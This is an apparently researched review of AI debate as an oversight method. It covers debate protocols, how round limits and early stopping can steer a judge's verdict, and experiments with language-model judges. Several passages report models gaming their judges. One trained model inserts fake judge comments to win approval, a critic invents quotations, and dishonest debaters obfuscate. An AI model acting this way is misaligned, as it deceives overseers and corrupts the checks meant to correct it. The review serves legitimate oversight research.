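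The honest side can follow this protocol with polynomial-time computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The amount of human judgement required doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it depends on how much small changes in individual judgements can change the final answer. Even if the final answer can change by no more than the judgements do, the protocol's formula requires roughly 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The constants in such proofs are usually very loose, and a practical version would need far fewer samples.

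Alice also has to be able to write the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation even when an argument a person could check is far too long to produce. The debaters then have to explore a small part of that long argument, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

### Estimating instead of locating

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the next round repeats the process on that subclaim. After a fixed number of rounds, the protocol compares Bob's last estimate with a human judgement.

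Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate is off by 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw this way.

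The protocol favours honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An argument that most studies support a drug has a ρ of 4 if two thirds of them do. An argument that needs ten subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. The protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability.

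The last round matters most because it is the only one that compares Bob's estimates with human judgement. Earlier rounds only test whether the estimates are consistent with each other. The possible reward also grows by a factor of ρ each round, so in a debate with ρ = 4 that goes down five levels, the final comparison has 1,024 times the weight of the first consistency check. Ending this debate early would remove that comparison.

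The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's computation also grows by a factor of eight for every subclaim added to a step, so steps have to stay small. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier preprint, whose main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability.

### The instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) handles the same class of problems with a guarantee for each individual question. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses immediately if her answers don't imply her main claim (the consistency check), and she also loses if her argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims (the stability check). Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the process repeats on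 that subclaim. At the last level, a human judge checks the one remaining claim.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim and that a majority is enough. If there is no majority, at most 49 studies support the claim, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about a quarter, of choosing one she is wrong about. If Alice had instead said that 50 of the 99 studies supported her, being wrong about a single study would overturn the majority. Bob might then have only a 1 in 50 chance of choosing that study, so the stability check would reject her argument.

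With a stability limit of ρ and a recursion depth of d levels, the chance of catching a false claim in one run is at least 1/ρ^d. The table gives an example where ρ is 4 and each claim has 99 subclaims.

| Levels | Claims at the bottom of the full argument | Minimum chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 47 |
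| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |

An honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim, and repeating the protocol never causes a true claim to be rejected. The protocol is instance-optimal, meaning that no other protocol can do substantially better on the same argument using only people's judgements and no other information about how they reach them. The required number of checks grows as ρ^d for all such protocols.

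Repetition is this safe only if the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim in each run, the claim would have an 85% chance of losing at least once over 191 runs.

### What a designer can still control

When one of these theorems applies and the round limit meets its requirement, the honest side can force the right verdict. In the debate about primes up to 1,024, the honest side wins with a limit of 10, 20 or 50 rounds, so a designer who wants the wrong answer can't get it by adding rounds. In some feature debates, by contrast, a longer limit could turn a right verdict into a wrong one. With a limit of five rounds, none of the theorems guarantees the outcome of the primes debate, and the verdict depends on how the judge handles an unsettled dispute.

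In the instance-optimal protocol, the requirement covers both depth and the number of runs. With 191 runs, a false claim three levels deep has at most about a 5% chance of surviving. If the designer adds two levels without adding runs, a dishonest Alice can use the extra levels to hide the flaw deeper, and her chance of surviving could rise to about 83%. A designer who wanted a false claim to pass could therefore deepen the debate and say this made it more thorough.

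Extra rounds can also let a debater influence the judge without changing the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. The debater can win honestly while choosing evidence that points towards maintenance. In the 2023 protocol, the paper finds, a debater could tilt every probability slightly with little effect on its chance of winning. The information this gave the judge about the side issue could grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes letting the opponent challenge a consistent tilt across many rounds, which requires more work from the judge.

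The results on PSPACE and on how little the judge needs to read also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which present models don't have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem in their 2026 paper. The theorems show only that a winning honest strategy exists, and training may not find it.

Judges are a problem too. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions, and the 2026 paper asks the same about judges whose workings the debaters can't see, such as large language models. (Experiments with model judges have given mixed results on longer debates.)

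Ordinary questions also rarely divide into steps that a judge can check. In the physics debates at OpenAI, dishonest debaters avoided questions and exploited ambiguous wording. Informal debates didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Anyone can count a circuit's gates and work out how many rounds are enough, but nobody can yet do that for a debate about whether a bridge is safe, so neither a designer nor a critic can show whether a limit of three rounds meets the requirement.

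## What does it add if the designer can stop the exchange midway?

A designer who can end the exchange at any moment can see who is ahead before stopping it, instead of having to guess in advance which side a round limit will favour. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2007 as *Influence through ignorance*, calculates the value of this power. One of its examples is the chair of a hiring committee, who can ask for another reference letter or call the vote. Every member sees each letter when the chair does, so the chair controls only when the letters stop.

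### How the model works

A "leader" controls the flow of evidence about a claim that is either true or false, and a "decision-maker" acts on that evidence. In an AI debate, the leader would be the designer and the decision-maker would be the judge. Both start with the same probability p that the claim is true. Evidence arrives as a series of signals, each of which points the right way with a fixed probability above 1/2. Both see each signal as it arrives and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. After each signal, the designer decides whether to allow another, at no cost.

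When the signals stop, the judge approves the claim, refuses it or does neither. Suppose a correct approval or refusal is worth 1.5 to the judge, a wrong one 0, and doing neither 1. Approving then makes sense only if the judge puts the probability that the claim is true at 2/3 or more, and refusing only at 1/3 or less. The designer wants approval whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose the designer stops as soon as the shared belief reaches an upper value pH or a lower value pL. The probability of reaching the upper value first is

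(p − pL) / (pH − pL).

The formula follows from a basic property of Bayesian beliefs. People who expect the next letter to make them more confident should already be more confident now. The average of the beliefs they might end up with must therefore equal their starting belief, p. If the belief ends at pH with probability q and at pL otherwise, then q × pH + (1 − q) × pL = p, and solving for q gives the formula.

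The quality of the signals doesn't appear in the formula. A more reliable signal is more likely to point the right way, but when it is wrong, it moves the belief further in the wrong direction. Brocas and Carrillo show that these effects cancel out, so better signals only make the belief reach one of the two values sooner. This holds exactly only if the belief moves in tiny steps and stops right on the chosen value.

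A designer who gets little or nothing unless the judge approves has no reason to stop when the judge's belief is low, because more evidence might still raise it. The lower belief at which the exchange stops is then close to 0, and the chance of approval is p/pH, where p is the prior and pH is the approval threshold. With a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 2/3, that chance is 3/4. All true claims eventually pass, and so do half of the false ones.

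### A worked example

Now suppose each signal is right 60% of the time. A favourable signal multiplies the odds by 1.5, and an unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. If the belief starts at 1/2, a lead of one favourable signal raises it to 0.6 and a lead of two raises it to 0.69, so approval at 2/3 needs a lead of two.

If the claim is true, favourable signals win out in the long run, and the lead is certain to reach two at some point. If the claim is false, the chance of ever being one ahead is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and the chance of ever being two ahead is 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.44. A designer who may stop at will therefore gets approval with probability 0.72, the average of 1 and 0.44. (This is a little below 3/4 because the belief jumps past 2/3 to 0.69.)

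With a limit of four signals fixed in advance, the judge approves only if at least three are favourable, which is a lead of two or more. This happens for 48% of true claims and 18% of false ones, so the overall chance of approval is 0.33. With five signals, the lead is always an odd number, so the claim needs a lead of at least three, or at least four favourable signals. The chance of approval drops to 0.21. A claim that was ahead by three to one after four signals fails if the fifth goes against it.

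No fixed limit gives the designer more than a 0.5 probability of ending with a lead of two or more in favour. The two kinds of claim mirror each other, so over all claims, a lead of two or more against is exactly as likely, and an exchange can't end with both.

The table compares a fixed limit with the same number used as a maximum, where the designer may stop earlier.

| Number of signals | Approved, fixed limit | False claims approved, fixed limit | Approved, designer may stop early | False claims approved, designer may stop early |
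|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

A longer exchange exposes more false claims under a fixed limit, and 100 signals expose nearly all of them. If the designer may stop early, a higher maximum instead lets more false claims through, because each has more chances to be ahead by two signals at some point. With four signals, the outcomes differ only for claims that receive two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones. All four count under a fixed limit, but a designer who can stop ends the exchange after the first two.

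The designer also does better with many weak signals than with a few strong ones. If each signal is right 90% of the time, one favourable signal takes the belief to 0.9, well past the threshold of 2/3, and the designer's chance of approval is 0.56. If each signal is right 51% of the time, the designer can stop when the belief is almost exactly 2/3, and the chance of approval is 0.74.

The judge in this model reasons correctly. In the 60% example, 69% of approved claims are true, which is exactly what the judge believes when approving them. The judge earns less because the designer cuts off the evidence. If belief can stop exactly on the threshold, the judge earns 1.125 on average when the designer can stop at will, compared with 1.5 if the evidence ran until the truth was clear. Some designers also value the judge neither approving nor rejecting, for example because a postponed decision keeps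 a project alive. If that outcome is worth more than half as much to them as approval, they stop when the judge's belief reaches either 1/3 or 2/3. The judge then earns 1 on average, the same as with no evidence.

A judge who demands more certainty can be easier to steer. Suppose a designer wants to avoid refusal, and the judge's belief starts at 0.4. If the judge approves when that belief reaches 2/3 and refuses when it falls to 1/3, the designer gets approval 20% of the time. If the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2, the designer gets it 33% of the time, because the evidence has more room to turn around before the judge refuses. The stricter thresholds do reduce the designer's chances when the judge starts out leaning towards approval.

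### When the power disappears

The designer's gain depends on the judge having a threshold. Brocas and Carrillo describe a committee whose chance of hiring a candidate rises in a straight line with the quality its discussions reveal. The chair then gains nothing from controlling the discussion, because the average final belief is the same no matter when the chair stops. In the 60% example, the judge's belief ends at 0.69 with probability 0.72 and near 0 otherwise, which averages to the starting belief of 0.5. This designer would therefore gain nothing from an AI judge that reports a probability, until someone turned that probability into a pass or a fail. The chair does gain if the committee always hires above some level of quality and responds in a straight line only below it.

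In one variant of the model, the designer collects evidence in private and then chooses what to show. This secrecy gives the designer no extra power. If the judge can verify what the designer shows and knows what the designer wants, the judge will assume the worst about anything missing. The designer might as well reveal everything, and the outcome is the same as before. Stopping early is different. The designer doesn't know what evidence would have come next, so the judge can't infer anything from the decision to stop.

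The judge's best protection in the model is the right to reopen the inquiry. Brocas and Carrillo let the judge give up some payoff to learn the truth after the designer stops. The designer then has to keep providing evidence until the judge is sure enough that learning the truth isn't worth that loss. In the table, the judge's payoffs are as before, the prior is 1/2 and the belief moves in tiny steps.

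| Cost of reopening | Belief at which the designer can stop | Chance of approval | False claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

If the judge loses nothing by reopening the exchange, the designer gets approval only for true claims. The judge never reopens it in this model, because the designer stops only when reopening would not be worthwhile for the judge. The right to reopen can therefore constrain the designer even if it is never used, provided the designer believes the judge would use it.

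Competition between sources of evidence also weakens the effect. *Too Much Information?* (2008), a press release from the economists' university, USC, reports that the effect can even vanish in some circumstances. In its drug-testing example, a company may publish every result and still decide not to run a follow-up trial. That decision can backfire, because the company doesn't know what the trial would have shown. Five years after Merck launched its painkiller Vioxx, a study it funded to see whether the drug also worked against colon polyps showed that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks.

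*Information Gatekeepers*, a laboratory experiment, let two opponents buy public evidence before someone else decided. As the theory predicts, players bought more when their own cost was low and when their opponent's was high. They made mistakes about 15% of the time, more often by buying too much than too little. The equivalent in a debate would be to let either debater ask for another round. The resignation rule in the 2018 debate proposal already gives the losing side this right.

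### Repeated looks at accumulating data

Medical statisticians faced this problem decades earlier. Armitage (2013), in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, recalled first meeting it in wartime factories, where inspectors tested a small sample of fuses from each batch. They passed or failed the batch if the result was clear and took more samples if it wasn't. Stopping early saved effort, and in a medical trial it can also spare patients the worse treatment.

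The danger comes from testing repeatedly for a significant difference and stopping when one appears. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good treatments. Statisticians knew that someone who never stopped testing was certain to find a "significant" difference eventually, but not whether this took an unrealistic number of tests. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed that with tests at regular intervals, the chance of a false finding rises to about 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty.

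In 1974, Klim McPherson explained the problem to doctors in two simple tables. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that he corrected for ten tests by requiring significance at the 1.07% level each time, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to 5%. He also told researchers to write the number and timing of the tests into the plan beforehand, which is the starting point for modern sequential tests.

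The statistician Frank Anscombe wrote in 1963 that "sequential analysis is a hoax". As a Bayesian, he thought researchers should interpret the data they have, whatever their reason for stopping. The Brocas–Carrillo model suggests that he was right about interpretation, but that this doesn't settle who should control the stopping. The judge is correct to assign the claim a probability of 0.69 no matter why the evidence ended, but a designer who controls the stopping still gets approval 72% of the time instead of at most 50%.

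Unlike a fixed 5% test, a threshold on belief caps the share of false claims that pass. In the 60% example, the cap is 44%, however long the designer waits. But the cap is of limited use if the judge starts from the wrong prior. Suppose only one claim in ten is true, but the judge starts from 1/2. If the designer stops at will, the judge approves all the true claims and 44% of the false ones, so only one approved claim in five is true. With a fixed limit of 100 signals, 87% of approved claims would be true. Armitage had doubts about Anscombe's approach, partly because it meant turning researchers' "usually vague prior beliefs" into numbers.

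### What carries over to AI debate

To control the outcome by stopping the exchange, a designer only needs a verdict that depends on a threshold and a judge whose belief moves up and down along the way, and debates often have both. In the six-fact example of the feature-debate model, a designer who wants "yes" can get it by ending the debate after the first round, without knowing beforehand what evidence each side holds. In the odd-or-even example with four unlikely facts, the judge changes sides with every fact, so the designer can get either verdict by choosing when to stop.

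However, debaters choose arguments that respond to each other, unlike the signals in the model. This can make stopping more powerful than the formula suggests, because the designer can often predict the next argument. Anyone following the holiday debate could guess that Alice would object to Bali, and ending the debate before an obvious objection is safer for the designer than ending it before a random signal. But if the designer could foresee the reply, the decision to stop is evidence, and a sensible judge would count an abrupt ending against the side it helped. The model rules out this defence. Allowing a stop only at the end of a complete round reduces the designer's advantage but doesn't remove it, because one side still speaks last.

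Debaters would also adapt if they knew the exchange might end at any moment. Each side should then present its strongest argument first and avoid cases that need several rounds to build. Heckett and Conitzer treat such adaptation as the central difficulty in designing a debate, since debaters choose arguments to suit whatever rule decides the winner. The probabilities in the worked example would therefore change once the debaters knew that someone could stop them.

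Repeating a whole review until it passes is a different power again, because the earlier failures need not count against the work.

Whether model judges update their beliefs as theories of AI debate often assume is a separate problem. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), for example, assumes a judge who applies Bayes' rule and debaters with only limited power to sway that judge. The assumption that judges apply Bayes' rule has some support. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families, all trained only to predict text, and found that the larger and more capable ones came closer to Bayes' theorem.

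*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on criminal cases from London's Old Bailey. The models received the evidence in three rounds, with the strongest evidence of guilt either first or last. GPT-5, instructed to update by Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases after the first round when the strongest evidence came first, and in 22% when it came last. A perfect Bayesian might show a similar gap, since the first round contained different evidence in each order. The gap therefore mostly measures what a designer could gain by choosing the order and stopping after one round.

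After three rounds, the models had seen the same evidence in either order, so a perfect Bayesian would give the same verdict both ways. The models' verdicts were only partly consistent. Strong evidence had a lasting extra influence when it came early, even when the models were told to follow Bayes' rule. In the 2026 debates by Carro and colleagues, the prompt gave each model judge a prior belief and told it to change its mind only for strong enough reasons, but the reading order still changed many verdicts.

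The formula relies on nobody being able to predict the direction of the next change in belief. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that this property holds for models that exchange answers in a group, if each model's neighbours on average believe in the correct answer as strongly as the model does. Under that condition, more rounds don't change a model's expected belief, but someone who stops the group at a convenient moment can still gain.

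He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether real models have this property. A separate model rated how strongly each model believed a statement before and after a step of reasoning, and the researchers measured whether the first rating predicted the change, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian. When models reasoned alone, they tended to become more convinced of what they already thought. A higher starting belief predicted a larger upward change in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions.

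Debate, in which a model argued against a copy of itself, gave less consistent results. The link was statistically significant in none of 18 combinations for forecasting questions, 4 of 18 for value-laden questions and 11 of 18 for decisions on academic papers. The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4, and its ratings came from another model rather than from a judge deciding a debate.

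If a judge becomes entrenched in this way, the designer can gain from controlling the length of the exchange even without a threshold. A judge who starts out leaning towards approval will tend to lean further with each round, so a longer exchange raises both the average belief and the chance of a pass. The reverse holds for a judge who starts out doubtful, so a designer who wants approval would do better to stop that exchange early.

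## Do longer debates help the judge?

Extra rounds usually do little to improve an AI judge's average accuracy, and in some experiments they lower it. The clearest benefit so far comes from a study in which the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. But individual verdicts can change even when the average doesn't, and most studies didn't count those changes.

### Early experiments on the number of rounds

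The first tests used very short debates between people. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran one-turn and then two-turn debates about long texts the judges had not read. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy. The results left open whether the debates were too short or the format itself didn't help.

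Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, varied the number of rounds, up to a maximum of six. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposing answers to 400 questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. For each turn, a debater wrote 16 candidate arguments, and a model picked the most persuasive one.

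AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Weaker judges, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, lost significant accuracy after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate.

Khan and colleagues nevertheless used three rounds in their main experiments. Three was the fewest that let each debater make a case, criticise the opponent's and defend their own. It also let human judges ask questions twice, and Michael and colleagues had found that human judges tended to end debates too early. If only the accuracy of AI judges had mattered, a limit of one or two rounds would have been just as easy to justify. With three rounds, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had only the question and the two answers.

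Khan and colleagues suggest that the debater defending the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, partly because the honest debater chooses quotations badly. They found that the honest debater used evidence poorly in 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong. Honest debaters often missed a quotation that would have settled the question, or repeated an old one instead of finding a new one.

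Another of their measurements suggests the opposite. GPT-4-Turbo, which chose between candidate arguments, rated the dishonest side's arguments as less persuasive in later rounds and the honest side's as more persuasive. But GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge didn't fall, so the explanation may apply only to weaker judges.

In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with the number of rounds. The judge could question the consultant after each argument, and Khan and colleagues think that asking more questions made the judge less willing to accept whatever the consultant argued. Consultants became less persuasive when defending either the right or the wrong answer, but since accuracy rose, the drop must have been larger for the wrong answer.

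Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of questions, with 128 from each of nine tasks. In three tasks the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and in the other six, which included maths, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Cutting the exchange from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy in either debate or consultancy.

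Whether the judge lacked information mattered more than the length of the debate. When the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than answering alone. When nothing was hidden, debate gave little or no advantage to judges weaker than the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges could often answer the story questions from the evidence in the first round, so later criticism would add nothing. They call the lack of improvement a mildly negative sign for debate, but note that their debaters were not trained to debate and that trained ones might learn to use later rounds better.

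### Speaking second and speaking at the same time

In both experiments the debaters normally wrote each round's arguments at the same time. This removes the advantage of speaking last, which may have helped the second speakers in Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates. But neither side can answer the other's final statement, so a false claim that appears only in the last round still goes unchallenged.

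Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous turns with a version in which one debater replied to the other. They found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy and concluded that any advantage from speaking second was unimportant. But average accuracy can't show that, because it can stay the same even when speaking order affects the verdict. Suppose a judge is right in 80% of simultaneous debates. When the debaters take turns, the judge is right 90% of the time if the honest side speaks second and 70% of the time if it speaks first. If each side speaks second equally often, the average is still 80%, but reversing the order would change at least 20 verdicts in every 100. To detect the advantage, researchers have to measure accuracy separately for each order.

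Even when debaters write simultaneously, the judge still has to read one argument first. Khan and colleagues had AI judges read each debate twice, with the sides swapped the second time. Some verdicts changed, and in some of those cases GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident in both of its conflicting answers.

Kenton and colleagues also found that judges often favoured the answer in one position, and did so more in debate than in other protocols. Running both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, so they concluded that choosing the order at random was enough. Random ordering works for measuring a protocol, but when a single verdict matters, it means that chance decides some outcomes.

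### What the critic's first message contributes

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models and separated the effect of the first criticism from that of the later speeches. One model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem. A copy of the same model, the critic, then decided whether the answer was right and explained why. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. In each of the two rounds that followed, both wrote their speeches simultaneously. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

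They compared four versions:

- The judge saw only the proposer's answer.
- The judge saw the answer and the proposer's speeches defending it. This is a form of consultancy in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.
- The judge saw the answer and the critic's opening message.
- The judge saw the full debate, including the later speeches.

The third version is the control that isolates the effect of the later speeches (rebuttals). If rebuttals help, the full debate should score higher than the critic's opening alone.

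Elasky and colleagues scored judges with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. A judge who approves everything scores badly, even if most answers are right.

Compared with consultancy, the full debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of debater and judge. For the other two pairs, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. In these, Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B. (Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the last number gives a model's size in billions of parameters.)

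In that Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.66 with only the answer and 0.69 after consultancy. It scored 0.85 with the answer and the critic's opening message, and 0.83 after the full debate. The difference between the critic's opening and the full debate was not statistically significant in any of the three successful pairs. The full debate cost two to four times as much to run.

The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. The Qwen judge's original instructions told it to be sceptical of the proposer's defence and to work through examples itself. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's advantage over it halved, from 14 points to 7. Under these simpler instructions, debate scored the same with and without rebuttals.

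#### When a critic helps

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected a total as impossible only if it was smaller than the number of nodes. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is higher than that, for example 5 for a tree with three nodes. Without the critic, the judge had approved the program after retracing the problem's examples. With the critic's objection, the judge tried three nodes and a total of 3, saw that the program produced a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

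In one failed case, the critic's last speech correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output when the input was 0. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and then approved the program with 99% confidence. The longer debate had produced better evidence, but the judge didn't use it.

Elasky and colleagues had another model review how judges reached their correct verdicts. The two judges that gained nothing from debate did less checking of their own when a critic was present, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Without a critic, 67% to 82% of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts involved real checking, compared with 16% to 31% with one.

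In the three successful pairs, by contrast, the judge's score after the critic's opening was already within three points of the critic's own, so the judge had little more to learn from the critic by reading further. The tasks also suit a short exchange, because a single failing input is enough to refute a program and the judge can check it. This resembles the case in the theory where the opponent can defeat a claim by naming one false step. The results don't show that one reply is enough when refuting a claim takes several steps. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of their work, Elasky and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the pattern will hold for research plans or long projects.

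A second round can also do harm. *MADRAG* (2026) describes an essay-marking system in which one model argues for an essay's merits, another criticises it, and a judge scores it. Going from one round to two sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores. The suggested reason is that longer debates become wordier, wander off the point and contradict themselves. Exchanges that began with the critic gave consistently poor results. An essay mark rests on many small considerations, so a judge has no single decisive error to check.

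### Verdict flips behind a flat average

A judge can be equally accurate at two round limits and still reach different verdicts in many cases. If the judge is wrong 24% of the time at both limits, the two sets of verdicts could match in every case or differ in up to 48% of them.

Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues report how accuracy changed with the number of rounds, but not how many verdicts flipped. Elasky and colleagues counted flips by comparing each judge's verdict after the critic's opening with its verdict on the same question after the full debate. The last two columns of the table follow from their counts and the change in each judge's error rate.

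| Debater and judge | Questions | Verdicts that flipped | Wrong verdicts put right | Right verdicts made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 1 (0.8%) | 1 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 119 | 7 (5.9%) | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 36 (3.7%) | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 63 (6.4%) | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 988 | 132 (13.4%) | 67 | 65 |

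Across all five pairs, rebuttals changed 239 of 3,185 verdicts, correcting 123 and making 116 wrong. Most of these changes came from the two judges that had gained nothing from debate. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 132 verdicts but lowered the error rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

Some of the changes in verdict may be random variation, since the comparison uses only one verdict per version. But random variation should change about as many verdicts in one direction as in the other. With Qwen3-4B, 104 verdicts changed from rejecting the proposer's answer to approving it, and only 28 changed the other way.

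A designer could use that lopsided shift to control the outcome. With the rebuttals included, Qwen3-4B wrongly rejected fewer correct answers (7.5% of all cases instead of 11.4%) but wrongly approved more incorrect ones (14.9% instead of 11.1%), so its overall approval rate rose by almost eight percentage points. A company that wanted a judge to approve more of its model's answers could include the rebuttals, and anyone who checked only the accuracy would see almost no difference.

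One-sided speeches had a larger effect. When the proposer defended its answer to Opus 4.5 with no critic present, 42 of 119 verdicts changed, 39 of them to approval. Accuracy improved because the judge had been rejecting many correct answers. Wrongful rejections fell from 21.0% of cases to 2.5%, but wrongful approvals rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, further rounds made the judge less trusting, so longer one-sided exchanges don't have a consistent effect. One difference is that their judge could ask questions, while Elasky and colleagues' judges only read the speeches.

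Rebuttals can also lead the judge to make an error that has nothing to do with either side's arguments. In one programming debate, both debaters correctly agreed that a solution worked, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected it after reading the full debate because of a bug the judge had invented. The line of code above the supposed bug prevented that problem. Elasky and colleagues found that this judge tended to invent failing examples in debates where it accepted a correct solution after the critic's opening but later rejected it. They suspect that its instructions to check independently encouraged this.

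### Training with two turns or three

All of these experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests what happens when models learn from the judge's verdicts. In this 2026 study, Google DeepMind researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and did not change during training. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress and never showed them to the judge.

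In the one-turn version, "Alice" solves a problem and the judge decides whether her answer is right. In the two-turn version, "Bob" criticises her solution before the judge decides. In the three-turn version, Alice then replies to Bob. The same model plays both parts. Alice's reward is the share of the judge's eight votes that she wins, and Bob gets the rest.

In one-turn debates, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob into its solutions. It did this about 90% of the time by the point when training was 30% complete. The judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse. With two turns, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for one turn and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

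A third turn made no further difference with this judge in preliminary runs. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts were most reliable with three turns and least reliable with one, and the model's maths was also best with three and worst with one. Three turns with the weakened judge produced almost as many correct answers as two turns with the normal one.

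The transcripts suggest why the reply helped. In the two-turn version, Bob learned to bluff the weakened judge. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the question, and the judge often believed him. With a third turn, Alice could answer him. Her replies relied partly on bold type, capital letters and accusations, which the researchers had not hoped for, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics.

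The third turn also changes who speaks last, so this comparison doesn't show whether the extra exchange or the last word made the difference. A four-turn version, with Bob speaking last again, would help separate the two effects. The result does fit one part of the theory, that the honest side needs a chance to answer a false objection when the judge can't recognise it as false. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the weakest judge also became less likely to reject correct answers once it saw rebuttals, but its wrongful approvals rose by the same amount.

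The length of each turn also mattered. When the researchers set no word limit on Bob's criticism, it grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The number of turns was the same in all these runs, so a designer who fixed that number but set no word limit could still bias the outcome. Khan and colleagues had seen the same preference in their AI judges and also capped the length of each argument.

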